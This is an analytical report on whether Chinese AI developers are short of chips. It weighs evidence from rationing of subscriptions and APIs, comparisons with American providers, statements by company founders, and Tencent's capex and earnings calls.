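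In October, Zhipu compensated some subscribers whose model had seemed to become less intelligent, according to 金融界's *智谱就GLM Coding Plan“降智”发补偿通知，预告新模型发布后再赠额度重置机会* (2026). This item, also software-generated, gives no cause. A provider can save computing power by storing the model's parameters less precisely or by making it reason for less time, and users may notice worse answers. An ordinary bug can look the same to them. When Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025, Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand.

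### What each kind of limit reveals

Halting sales is usually the most informative limit, because the company gives up revenue, though how much depends on what it was selling. DeepSeek stopped selling access by the token, whereas Moonshot and Zhipu stopped selling fixed-fee monthly plans. A programmer who runs a coding agent all day on a fixed-fee plan may cost more to serve than the fee brings in, so a company could stop selling such plans for purely commercial reasons. Moonshot's pause is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of a compute shortage than DeepSeek's, though its public appeal for patience makes a purely commercial motive unlikely.

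Quotas are harder to interpret because every fixed-fee service needs some. They become informative when a company tightens them for people who have already paid, or when customers pay large sums to get around them, as Moonshot's business clients did.

Users can observe queues and slow replies without the company announcing them. These delays appear when requests arrive faster than the servers can finish them, and a company would have little reason to fake them for marketing. They show only whether capacity meets demand at that moment. A queue on the day after a launch is normal, but one that returns every afternoon for months means the company has not caught up with its regular demand.

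A price rise may be the most ambiguous sign of scarcity, since higher costs, stronger demand and a wish for profit can all cause one. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. 虎嗅网 puts these at more than three times and nearly four times the prices of the previous model, K2.6. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, 3.25 times the 32 billion that the K2 models use. This extra computation accounts for most of the price increase, so scarcity explains little of it.

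Moonshot's short-lived subscription changes are a better candidate for rationing by price. The old 699-yuan plan came with a coding allowance of 60 units and the new one with 40, so each unit would have cost 50% more on the same model. But 虎嗅网 offers another explanation, that Moonshot was hurrying to list its shares in Hong Kong and wanted to look profitable. It is also unclear whether scarcity led ByteDance to introduce paid tiers for its Doubao chatbot in May 2026, at 68 to 500 yuan. A headline in 每日经济新闻's *月之暗面Kimi称算力紧缺* (2026) attributes the move to the computing bill for 345 million monthly users, but a company with a large bill has a reason to charge even if it can get all the chips it wants.

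### Limits at American companies

The closest American parallel slightly predates the Chinese cases. On 14 November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was pausing new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions because a surge in use had exceeded its capacity. OpenAI resumed sales on 13 December, and Altman thanked customers for waiting while the company found more GPUs. The pause lasted 29 days, ten days longer than DeepSeek's suspension of API credit sales in 2025.

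American companies announced several further limits in 2025 and 2026:

- 27 February 2025: OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Altman wrote that the company was "out of GPUs" and would add tens of thousands the following week.
- 27 March 2025: OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in ChatGPT. "Our GPUs are melting," Altman wrote.
- 28 August 2025: Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers and blamed people who ran its coding tool around the clock or shared accounts.
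- November 2025: Google cut free use of its Nano Banana Pro image generator to two images a day, citing high demand.
- March 2026: Anthropic made its five-hour usage allowances run down faster during weekday peak hours.

Moonshot's remark that its GPUs were "feeling it" may allude to Altman's. Like Zhipu's afternoon rate, the last item uses a subscriber's allowance to shift work out of the busiest hours.

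American cloud companies were also short of computing capacity, although they had the money and the legal right to buy Nvidia's newest chips. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company expected to be short until at least the end of its financial year in June 2026. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expected supply to remain tight relative to demand through 2026.

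American providers that ran short of capacity did not always lack chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's problem was a lack of powered buildings and that it might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. This explanation is less likely in China. Fortune (2026) reports that heavy Chinese investment in generation and transmission makes data-centre capacity easier to add, and that power costs less than in many parts of the United States. A capacity shortage is therefore more likely to be caused by a lack of chips at a Chinese company than at an American one.

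Both countries also face a shortage of memory chips. SK Hynix, the South Korean company that leads in high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026. Nvidia and Huawei both depend on this type of memory, so Chinese developers would face some of the pressure even without export controls. But the shortage hurts Chinese chipmakers more, because the United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

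### Are the Chinese limits harsher?

Zhipu's cap was unusually long, lasting more than six times as long as OpenAI's 2023 pause, although Zhipu kept selling a fifth of its usual number of subscriptions each day and OpenAI sold none. Moonshot's pause lasted at least four days.

The type of limit differs more clearly. The American limits of 2025 and 2026 listed above mostly slowed down heavy users, restricted free ones or delayed a feature. In the same two years, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu turned away new customers who wanted to pay. Three companies are a small sample, and each had just released a popular product. OpenAI also stopped accepting new customers when it was young and suddenly popular. Company size may therefore explain part of the difference, since a large company such as Google can move chips between its many products.

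It is harder to establish whether Chinese providers limit access more often relative to use. A fair measure would be the share of demand that each company turned away, but providers do not normally publish how much demand they received or turned away. Counting announcements instead makes companies that ration quietly appear to ration less, because the count includes a start-up that posts an apology but not a cloud company that tells a client to wait until next quarter.

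Fortune reports that in the week of K3's release, the five most-used models on OpenRouter came from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu). Zhipu was therefore rationing its coding plan while serving one of the most popular models on the site. It was short of capacity relative to very large demand, which is different from having little capacity. However, OpenRouter's users are mostly developers looking for good value, so the ranking leaves out most of the traffic to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

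Low prices may partly explain why Chinese companies ran out of capacity more visibly. Charging much less than rivals attracts more requests and leaves less revenue from each one to pay for new servers. Moonshot's K3 is a partial counterexample. The testing company Artificial Analysis put its cost at about $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot still had to stop selling subscriptions.

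### When other companies can run the model

Moonshot published K3's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not do for their leading models. Any company with enough chips could then run K3 and sell access to it, which could relieve pressure on Moonshot's own capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as turning other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. By 27 July, eight days after the pause began, seven other providers were offering K3 on OpenRouter, according to Willison.

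A customer whom Moonshot turned away could therefore use K3 elsewhere, possibly on American servers with chips that Moonshot could not legally import. Moonshot's shortage was real, but it did not limit access to K3 for long. Most of the other hosts charged about the same as Moonshot. If Moonshot's price had included a large premium for scarce capacity, some of them could have undercut it. Most did not, which is further evidence that K3 is expensive to run, although hosts may also copy the developer's price in the first days.

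When a developer releases its weights, the end of rationing is also weaker evidence of new capacity than it would be at a company that keeps its models private. Once other hosts serve the excess demand, the developer may be able to reopen sales without adding chips.

### How much one limit should change an opinion

The American cases help to put rough numbers on the likelihood ratio. Suppose that "scarcity" means that a company cannot get chips that it could use profitably. Suppose also that a company with a popular model has a 90% chance of rationing access in a given year if it faces scarcity, and a 60% chance if it does not. Both figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. The second is high because successful companies often misjudge demand, need quotas for fixed-fee plans and launch products before all the servers are ready. The calculation is then:

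likelihood ratio = 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5

An analyst who began with even odds would move only to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60% (1.5 ÷ 2.5). An analyst who already thought scarcity 80% likely (4 to 1) because of the export controls would move only to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

The ratio is higher for signs that a company without scarcity would rarely show. It can rise even if the sign also becomes less likely under scarcity, as long as the chance of seeing it without scarcity falls by a larger proportion. The figures in the table are again assumptions, and each row starts from even odds of scarcity.

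| What the analyst observes | Chance with scarcity | Chance without scarcity | Ratio | New probability of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rationing during the year | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Paying customers turned away | 60% | 24% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Paying customers turned away for six months | 40% | 8% | 5 | 83% |
| No rationing during the year | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |

Zhipu's cap resembles the third row. Six months is long enough to rent or buy servers in a normal market, so a surprise launch no longer explains the cap well. The company's finances would be the next thing to check. The ratio should be lower if Zhipu could not pay for chips, and higher if it had cash and had tried to order them.

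The last row shows that, on these assumptions, a popular Chinese provider that went a whole year without rationing would change an analyst's opinion far more than one that rationed. News reports are a lopsided source because journalists write about closed sales pages much more often than open ones.

The calculation is also limited because its comparison group includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which were themselves short of capacity in 2025 and so are poor examples of companies without scarcity. If American companies that wanted more chips rationed access about as often as Chinese ones, rationing could still be good evidence that a company is short of compute. But it would not help show that a Chinese company is shorter of compute than its American rivals, which an argument about export controls has to establish.

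Zhipu's daily cap, its February price rise and its triple afternoon rate probably all came from one shortage, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Multiplying three likelihood ratios of 1.5 would give about 3.4 and raise a 50% probability to 77%, when the correct figure might be little more than 60%.

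## What have Chinese founders and researchers said about chips?

Founders and researchers at several Chinese developers have said they are short of chips, though most were comparing themselves with American rivals. The best-supported remark comes from DeepSeek, which wrote in December 2025 that one of its models lagged the leading closed models in knowledge because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute. A stronger claim, that chip supply determines how large a model DeepSeek can train, comes from a leaked transcript that the company has not confirmed. Other executives have emphasized risk-taking, data or method more than chips.

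### How to weigh a remark about chips

An executive who complains about chips may mean that the company has few of them, that it has fewer than its American rivals, or that chips are its binding constraint. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so that more of anything else would help little. A company with 100,000 chips could have far fewer than OpenAI but be held back mostly by poor data. Its founder could truthfully complain about the gap, but more chips would do little to improve its models.

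A remark deserves more weight if it gives a number or names a particular effect, if outsiders can check it, and if it goes against the speaker's interests, since companies seldom point out weaknesses in their own products without a reason. General complaints about chips carry little risk, and executives might make them whether or not chips were their main problem, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

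Speakers can also gain from saying either that they are short of chips or that they are self-sufficient. A founder who says chips are short has an excuse for trailing American models and a reason to ask investors for money, while one who says the company is self-sufficient reassures customers and pleases a government that wants Chinese chips to succeed.

### Liang Wenfeng's interview of July 2024

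Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that first paid for it. In July 2024, before DeepSeek was widely known, Waves, a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, asked Liang in an interview whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. He said that it had no such plans in the short term and that money had never been the problem: "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The translation is from the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race* (2024).

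Liang gave no number of chips in that answer. It is still more useful than a general complaint, because the contrast with money implies that DeepSeek could have paid for more chips if someone had been allowed to sell them.

Liang also estimated how much extra compute Chinese developers needed to match the best foreign results. Weaker model structures and training methods doubled the requirement, and learning less from the same data doubled it again:

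extra compute needed = 2 (structure and training) × 2 (data) = 4 times

At that rate, a Chinese team would need 40,000 chips for a job that a leading foreign team could finish in the same time on 10,000. This efficiency gap makes a chip shortage worse, but it comes from differences in method, so engineers can narrow it without buying more chips.

DeepSeek improved its methods within months. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on the better H100 and performed about as well as V3 or worse, though it also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Llama was also an easy model to beat on efficiency, as Liang had told Waves that its structure was about two generations behind the international frontier. The comparison therefore does not show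 that DeepSeek had caught up with the best foreign laboratories.

Elsewhere in the interview, Liang named obstacles to innovation other than chips. He said Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organize talented people. He was talking about Chinese industry in general, including rich companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, whereas his remark about chip bans concerned DeepSeek.

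Liang also said that anyone on the team could use the training cluster at any time without approval. A company severely short of chips would probably have controlled access more tightly. According to Waves, DeepSeek had a reserve of 10,000 A100s, which was enough for many small experiments at once. Its shortage in 2024 more likely affected the large training runs it wanted to do next.

### The AGI-Next meeting of January 2026

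On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing for AI researchers and companies. A panel moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that very optimistic.

Lin's explanation, in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, was largely about compute. Lin said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours", and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models. By contrast, Lin said, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

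If Lin was right about delivery, the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American company has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese company has 10 units and uses 80% for delivery. The American company then has 50 units for research and the Chinese company has 2, which is a 25-fold gap in research compute compared with a tenfold gap in total compute.

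It is less clear what Lin meant by delivery. Lin's team worked closely with Alibaba Cloud customers, so much of it was probably inference for them. But it could also include training models that Alibaba had promised to release, in which case customers' requests were not the only thing that crowded out research. By "ours", Lin may have meant Alibaba's or China's as a whole. ChinaTalk cut the panel discussion to about half its original length, which may have removed some context.

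Even so, Lin's remark is stronger evidence than most, because it describes how one company divided its compute and was an awkward admission for an employee of a company that sells computing power. It supports the claim that Alibaba had fewer chips than its American rivals and suggests that serving customers limited its research. Outsiders cannot check the proportions, because Alibaba does not publish them.

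Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned that the gap with American models might still be widening. Tang argued that Chinese successes with open models had made people overconfident, because the best American models were mostly closed. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that speakers agreed about the gap. Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, as Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* notes, so Tang's warning could have hurt the company.

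But Tang was talking about the quality of models, and a gap in quality can have many causes. In ChinaTalk's version, he did not blame chips for the gap, although Zhipu began capping sales of its coding plan 13 days later. His main concern about scaling was that each further increase in data and compute might improve models too little to justify the cost.

Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more optimistic and thought the chance of a Chinese AI leader was "quite high". Yao named lithography, the machinery that prints circuits onto chips, as a main bottleneck "if compute ultimately becomes" one, which suggests Yao saw a binding chip shortage as a possibility. Yao thought it mattered more that too few people in China would take big risks on unproven ideas.

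Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a training technique called Muon had doubled token efficiency, meaning that a model can learn as much from half as many tokens. Because training compute grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, the same chips could do about twice as much useful training. Such a gain would be about as large as the twofold data gap that Liang described in 2024. Any developer would value it, however, so Yang's interest in it does not show that Moonshot lacked chips.

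### What DeepSeek's technical reports add

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations) than leading closed models had used. DeepSeek planned to fix this by using more compute for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text.

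The statement names one effect of having less compute and admits a weakness in a product that DeepSeek was promoting. Outsiders can also check part of it, because DeepSeek publishes enough detail for them to estimate the compute used in pre-training. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For V4 Pro, this gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The figures for V4 come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

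| Model | Parameters used per token | Pre-training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4 Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4 Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek carried out its plan, using about three times as much compute to pre-train V4 Pro as it had used for V3. It reported that V4 Pro had significantly narrowed the gap in knowledge with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but still trailed it. This is what one would expect if a lack of compute had held V3.2 back, but DeepSeek also changed the model's design and training data, which could also explain the improvement.

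DeepSeek did not explain why it used less compute for V3.2. A chip shortage is one possibility, but V3.2 was an update of an older model. DeepSeek further pre-trained it on about 950 billion tokens, a small fraction of the 14.8 trillion used for V3. The company may also have preferred to save its chips for V4.

The final training runs would also fit on a fairly modest cluster. On 10,000 H800s, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would take less than 12 days, and V4 Pro would take about five weeks at the same efficiency. DeepSeek could probably have trained a somewhat larger model by running the training for longer. But it needs the same chips for the experiments that come before a run, and a team that ties them up for months learns little else in that time.

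In the V3.2 report, DeepSeek also wrote that open developers spent too little compute on post-training, the later stage that improves skills such as reasoning and tool use. It raised its own post-training compute to more than 10% of the amount used for pre-training. For a model of V3's size, 10% would be about 280,000 chip-hours, or less than 12 days on 1,000 chips. Any company able to train V3 would have had enough chips for that, so doing less post-training would have been mainly a matter of priorities.

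### The leaked investor meeting of 2026

In late July 2026, a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors spread online. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, dates the meeting to 20 May and describes the audience as the incoming investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. In the transcript, Liang says that the only real gap with the United States is resources, and gives figures:

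- DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.
- The largest American models used about 800 billion parameters per token, while Chinese models used tens of billions.
- Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, before any research.

Liang also says that DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on the compute it had, and would have gone further with more. This is the clearest statement by any Chinese founder that chips are the binding constraint on training. In 2024 Liang dismissed money as a problem, but he now attributes the shortage both to the difficulty of buying chips in China and to DeepSeek having less capital than its American rivals. The supply of chips appears to matter more, since Liang doubts that DeepSeek can find enough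 at reasonable prices to spend its new money within six months.

The transcript may not be accurate. Bloomberg did not verify it (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The Low Down, a newsletter that published an English version of the questions and answers, warns of possible errors. According to Beliūnas, speech recognition garbled the names of some competing models. It could have garbled numbers as well.

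Beliūnas found that one detail, Liang's rule of charging about six times the cost of computing, matches the profit margin that DeepSeek published in 2025. That is weak support, because a forger could have looked it up. Fan and Li provide better evidence that the meeting took place and that Liang's remarks leaked, though they don't confirm any particular number. They report that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because online reports of the remarks frustrated Liang.

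The chip figures are at least consistent with one another. Liang treats four Ascend 950s as equal to one of Nvidia's newest chips, so 200,000 Ascend 950s would equal 50,000 of Nvidia's. If an Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100, as Epoch AI estimates, 200,000 of them equal roughly 100,000 H100s. DeepSeek would have needed about five times its stated fleet to train a model as large as the largest American ones.

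ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the quotation is genuine, the admission was against his own interest, since it invites an American investigation. It also suggests that DeepSeek had better access to chips than its legal options alone would provide.

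Liang was speaking to investors, which is a reason both to trust and to discount the remarks. The host asked them not to pass on sensitive figures, including the number of chips, so Liang had less reason to tailor the remarks to the public. But a founder with investors' money to spend benefits from telling them that chips are the only thing missing and that each chip pays for itself in ten months.

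Liang was also more pessimistic in private than DeepSeek was in public. In its V4 report, DeepSeek put the model about three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning tests. In the transcript, Liang described DeepSeek as one to two years behind while using a twentieth of the compute. He may have been judging overall ability, which is harder to match than scores on reasoning tests.

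### Executives who played down chips

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has been the most prominent optimist about computing supply. On 14 November 2025 he predicted an oversupply of computing power, as Caixin (2025) reported when Huawei's minutes became public in December. He was speaking to programming-contest coaches and winners from more than 30 countries, according to *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025). His forecast of a later surplus could be right even if there was a severe shortage when he spoke. Huawei also sells AI chips, so he has a commercial reason to make Chinese supply sound secure.

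In June 2025, Ren argued that China could shrug off American controls through open-source design and chip packaging (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). Packaging can join several weaker chips so that they work like a stronger one, but this requires more chips, so it is little help to a country that cannot make enough of them.

Tencent's executives told investors in 2025 that the company had enough chips to train several more generations of models. If that was true, a shortage at DeepSeek or Alibaba did not extend to every large Chinese developer.

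Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, and Tencent's cloud chief, Dawson Tong, joined a panel at Davos that played down computing power in a different way. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the panellists broadly agreed that China was treating AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy rather than as a race for compute or ever-larger models. They were describing national policy to a foreign audience. Moonshot could support that policy and still want many more chips, and it ran short of serving capacity six months later.

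Few of these speakers thought talent or energy was the main obstacle. According to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, the entrepreneur Wang Qian said in a January 2026 discussion on Chinese state television that most people now accepted that China matched the United States in concentration of talent. Gaps in computing power and semiconductors remained. At AGI-Next, Yao counted electricity among China's strengths.

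A lack of high-quality labelled data is a stronger rival explanation. In the leaked meeting, Liang says that DeepSeek trails American companies in such data and that half of its core researchers are working on labelling. Liang expects this work to take about a year and says that neither money nor chips would speed it up. More chips would let DeepSeek train larger models and run more experiments, but by Liang's account it would still have to wait for better data.

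## What do Tencent's earnings calls show about its chip supply?

Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, has large games, advertising and cloud businesses, and trains its own AI models, called Hunyuan or Hy. It is listed in Hong Kong, and its executives take analysts' questions every quarter, so its earnings calls provide a more regular record than a start-up's notices. In 2025 the executives said Tencent had enough AI chips for its own work, but by November they admitted it had too few to rent to cloud customers. A year later, they saw no harm to the cloud business but expected a loss of advanced chips to affect the training of Tencent's next model.

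### A stockpile, then falling capex

In May 2025, a month after the US began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, an analyst asked Tencent's president, Martin Lau, how American policy was affecting the company's plans. Lau said Tencent had a "pretty strong stockpile" of chips and should have enough high-end ones to train "a few more generations" of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. He also said that smaller clusters could still give very good results, and that doubling inference efficiency was like doubling the number of GPUs.

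Lau did not say how many chips Tencent had, and the compute needed for a generation of models varies. Tencent could have had enough chips for several generations of modest models but too few for a model as large as the biggest American ones.

Tencent's recorded capex fell in each of the next two quarters. All figures are in billions of yuan.

| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
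|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 13.0 | about 19.6 |
| 2026 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 | not yet reported |

The figures for the first half of each year come from Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). The fourth-quarter figure for 2025 is an estimate based on Zhang's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*, which reports that capex was 63% higher in the next quarter.

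In November 2025 Tencent's executives told analysts that capex for the year would be below their earlier guidance but above the 2024 level, according to Tiger Brokers' *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*. They blamed the shortfall on "a change in terms of AI chip availability", as Gülen reported in *Tencent slows spending due to lack of GPUs* (2025).

On the same call, an analyst asked whether Tencent risked losing ground by investing too little. Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage* that Lau replied that the company had enough GPUs for internal use. "When AI chips are in short supply, we prioritize internal use," Lau said, adding that cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster.

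Tencent's capex was about 79 billion yuan in 2025, up from 77 billion in 2024. In March 2026, Lau told reporters that Tencent had spent less than it expected because it had trouble getting advanced AI chips (Mo and Kim, *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026*, 2026).

### Was it blocked supply or caution?

Lack of money does not explain the low spending. Tencent (2025) reported free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2025. That is the cash left after capital spending, and it was more than four times the capital spending for the quarter.

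Caution is a more serious alternative explanation, because Tencent was rebuilding its AI research at the time. Zhang reports that in May 2026 Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, compared the previous year's effort to a leaking ship. On the same day, Lau told analysts that Tencent had completely overhauled its model team and had rebuilt its training process from scratch in February. A company that is replacing its researchers and software has less use for a very large training cluster. Lau's 2025 statement that Tencent had enough chips may therefore have partly reflected modest plans.

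But caution does not explain why Tencent turned down cloud business. Lau described renting out compute as an investment with a clear return, since Tencent adds a margin to the cost of the hardware. A company that could buy chips but was nervous about AI would probably cut its riskier projects first. Blocked supply therefore better explains the low capex of 2025, although Tencent says the shortage limited its cloud sales and not its training.

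### The forecast of May 2026

Tencent executives explained the shortage in most detail in May 2026. They told analysts to expect much higher capex, especially in the second half of the year, as more Chinese-designed AI chips became available "month by month", according to the transcript of Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The transcript names Ma as the speaker, but The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending* and Zhang both attribute the forecast to James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer.

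Tencent's executives gave two causes for China's lack of GPUs. One was policy restrictions on importing some foreign chips, which could refer to Beijing's import limits, American export controls or both. The other was limited factory capacity for Chinese designs, which they said was easing as factories in China and neighbouring countries produced more. Tencent had no similar trouble buying ordinary processors or networking chips, so its shortage was specific to AI chips.

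The Decoder was sceptical, noting that on the same day Bloomberg had reported major shortages of chips, circuit boards and optical parts. But Tencent's spending rose as Mitchell had predicted. Third-quarter capex was 81.4 billion yuan, far above the forecast of 55.4 billion that 东方财富网 cites.

### Capex, cash payments and prepayments

Tencent's third-quarter capex was 527% higher than a year earlier, partly because spending in the year-earlier quarter was unusually low. It was only about three times as high as in the first quarter of 2025, the last quarter before the H20 licence requirement.

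Recorded capex is also only one of three measures of what Tencent was spending on compute in 2026 (again in billions of yuan):

| Measure | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded capex | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Cash paid for capex | 59.3 | 65.1 |
| Prepayments for compute | 51.4 | 86.0 |

Tencent's recorded capex covers mainly servers, software, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property. Tencent often pays after recording the spending, because suppliers typically allow 60 days for payment, according to Tiger Brokers. It also prepays for compute, but counts those prepayments in its operating cash flow, separately from its cash payments for capex.

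The prepayment figures come from comparing Tencent's free cash flow with and without them. 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*, gives both amounts for the third quarter:

prepayments = 16.9 − (−69.1) = 86.0 billion yuan

智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) gives the same total. Capex alone leaves out this money, but adding it to capex would overstate the number of chips Tencent had in use.

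Press reports sometimes treat different spending measures as the same. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026), for example, refers to "cash capex, or prepayments". Mitchell seems to have forecast the two separately. Prepayments had been abnormally high for two quarters and would fall, perhaps even reversing in some quarters, because Tencent had now signed long-term contracts. Cash payments for capex would stay near their peak through 2027.

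It is unclear what the prepayments bought. Companies normally class payments for equipment they will own as investing cash flows, but Tencent put these prepayments in operating cash flow, which suggests that it was reserving rented compute. Much of it may be for later years, because long-term prepayments, deposits and similar assets on Tencent's balance sheet grew from 24.5 billion yuan to 91.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Tencent does not identify the chips or their location in its results. If some are abroad, the overseas-rental rule of November 2026 could prevent Tencent from using capacity it has already paid for.

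### More chips, higher prices or early payment?

Higher prices account for some of the increase in capex. Lau said in November 2026 that equipment was expensive in 2026, would remain so in 2027 and should become much cheaper in 2028. But recorded capex was more than six times as high as a year earlier, so even if prices had doubled, Tencent would have bought about three times as much equipment.

Early payment can be tested with the 60-day terms. If deliveries arrive evenly, Tencent pays for the last two-thirds of a quarter's deliveries in the following quarter:

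expected payments = ⅔ × previous quarter's capex + ⅓ × current quarter's capex

For the third quarter of 2026, this gives about 62 billion yuan, close to the 65.1 billion that Tencent paid. For the first two quarters together, it gives about 63 billion, but Tencent paid about 96 billion. Tencent therefore seems to have paid many suppliers ahead of schedule in the first half of the year, as a buyer might do to secure scarce equipment. But paying early normally changes the cash figure and not recorded capex, so it does not explain the rise in capex.

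Tencent's balance sheet confirms that a lot of hardware arrived. Its property, plant and equipment grew by 49 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, after about 18 billion of depreciation, so the company must have added roughly 67 billion yuan of new assets.

Use of Tencent's services grew too. By early November, WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work, was processing more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to 智东西. Better software could explain part of this growth, because it now lets each chip produce more tokens. Still, Tencent almost certainly had many more working AI chips in late 2026 than a year earlier, though the increase was probably much smaller than 527%.

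### The call of November 2026

Tencent held its third-quarter call on 18 November 2026. Nvidia had said the day before that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, and the overseas-rental rule took effect the day after the call. The fullest account of the call is 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

Lau called the restrictions an obstacle for every Chinese company because they reduced the amount of advanced compute available to rent or build overseas. Lau said training would suffer and the next version of Tencent's model might take longer to release. Lau was much more confident about inference, saying that Tencent's models were efficient enough for Chinese suppliers to support it fully. In the long run, Lau expected all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips.

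Mitchell said that he had not yet seen the restrictions harm the cloud business. Domestic chips already ran efficient models such as Hy4 Flash well and processed far more tokens than Tencent had imagined a year earlier. Tencent was still adding compute from Chinese suppliers. 东方财富网 reports that executives also expected the new restrictions to speed up the development of domestic supply.

Lau was making a forecast, not reporting an actual delay. The restrictions were only days old, and Lau gave no release date or length of delay. 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Lau said more broadly that the American embargo would slow AI down but Chinese suppliers would catch up.

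The remark implies that Tencent still depended on advanced foreign compute for at least part of its training, even after months of rising domestic supply. If domestic chips could have replaced advanced foreign ones in training, losing access to the foreign ones would hardly have mattered. This dependence is consistent with the greater need for fast links between chips in training.

It is weaker evidence that Tencent had been short of training compute before November. In the same results, Ma said that Hy4 had reached the level of China's best models, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). Tencent had also released Hy3 earlier that year, and two new generations in one year are consistent with Lau's remark about the stockpile. But Tencent kept acquiring chips after that remark, so the stockpile alone may not have been enough.

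### Why cloud shortages are a poor measure of training compute

In November 2025 Tencent had enough chips for its own use but not for its cloud customers. In November 2026 its revenue from renting out GPUs was up more than 30% from a year earlier, according to 智东西, but Lau was warning about training compute. An outsider who judged Tencent's training compute by its cloud business would have been wrong both times.

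The first mismatch follows from Tencent's priorities. Mitchell said in May 2026 that Tencent had put many internal services ahead of its cloud business. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, uses 80,000 itself and rents out the other 20,000. If it loses 20,000 chips and protects its own work, it has none left to rent out, but its training continues unchanged. The cloud shortage shows only that the company cannot meet both internal and external demand.

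Advertising was one of the uses that Tencent protected. Morningstar's *Tencent Earnings* reports that growth in advertising revenue rose to 21% in the third quarter of 2025 despite the limits on GPU purchases.

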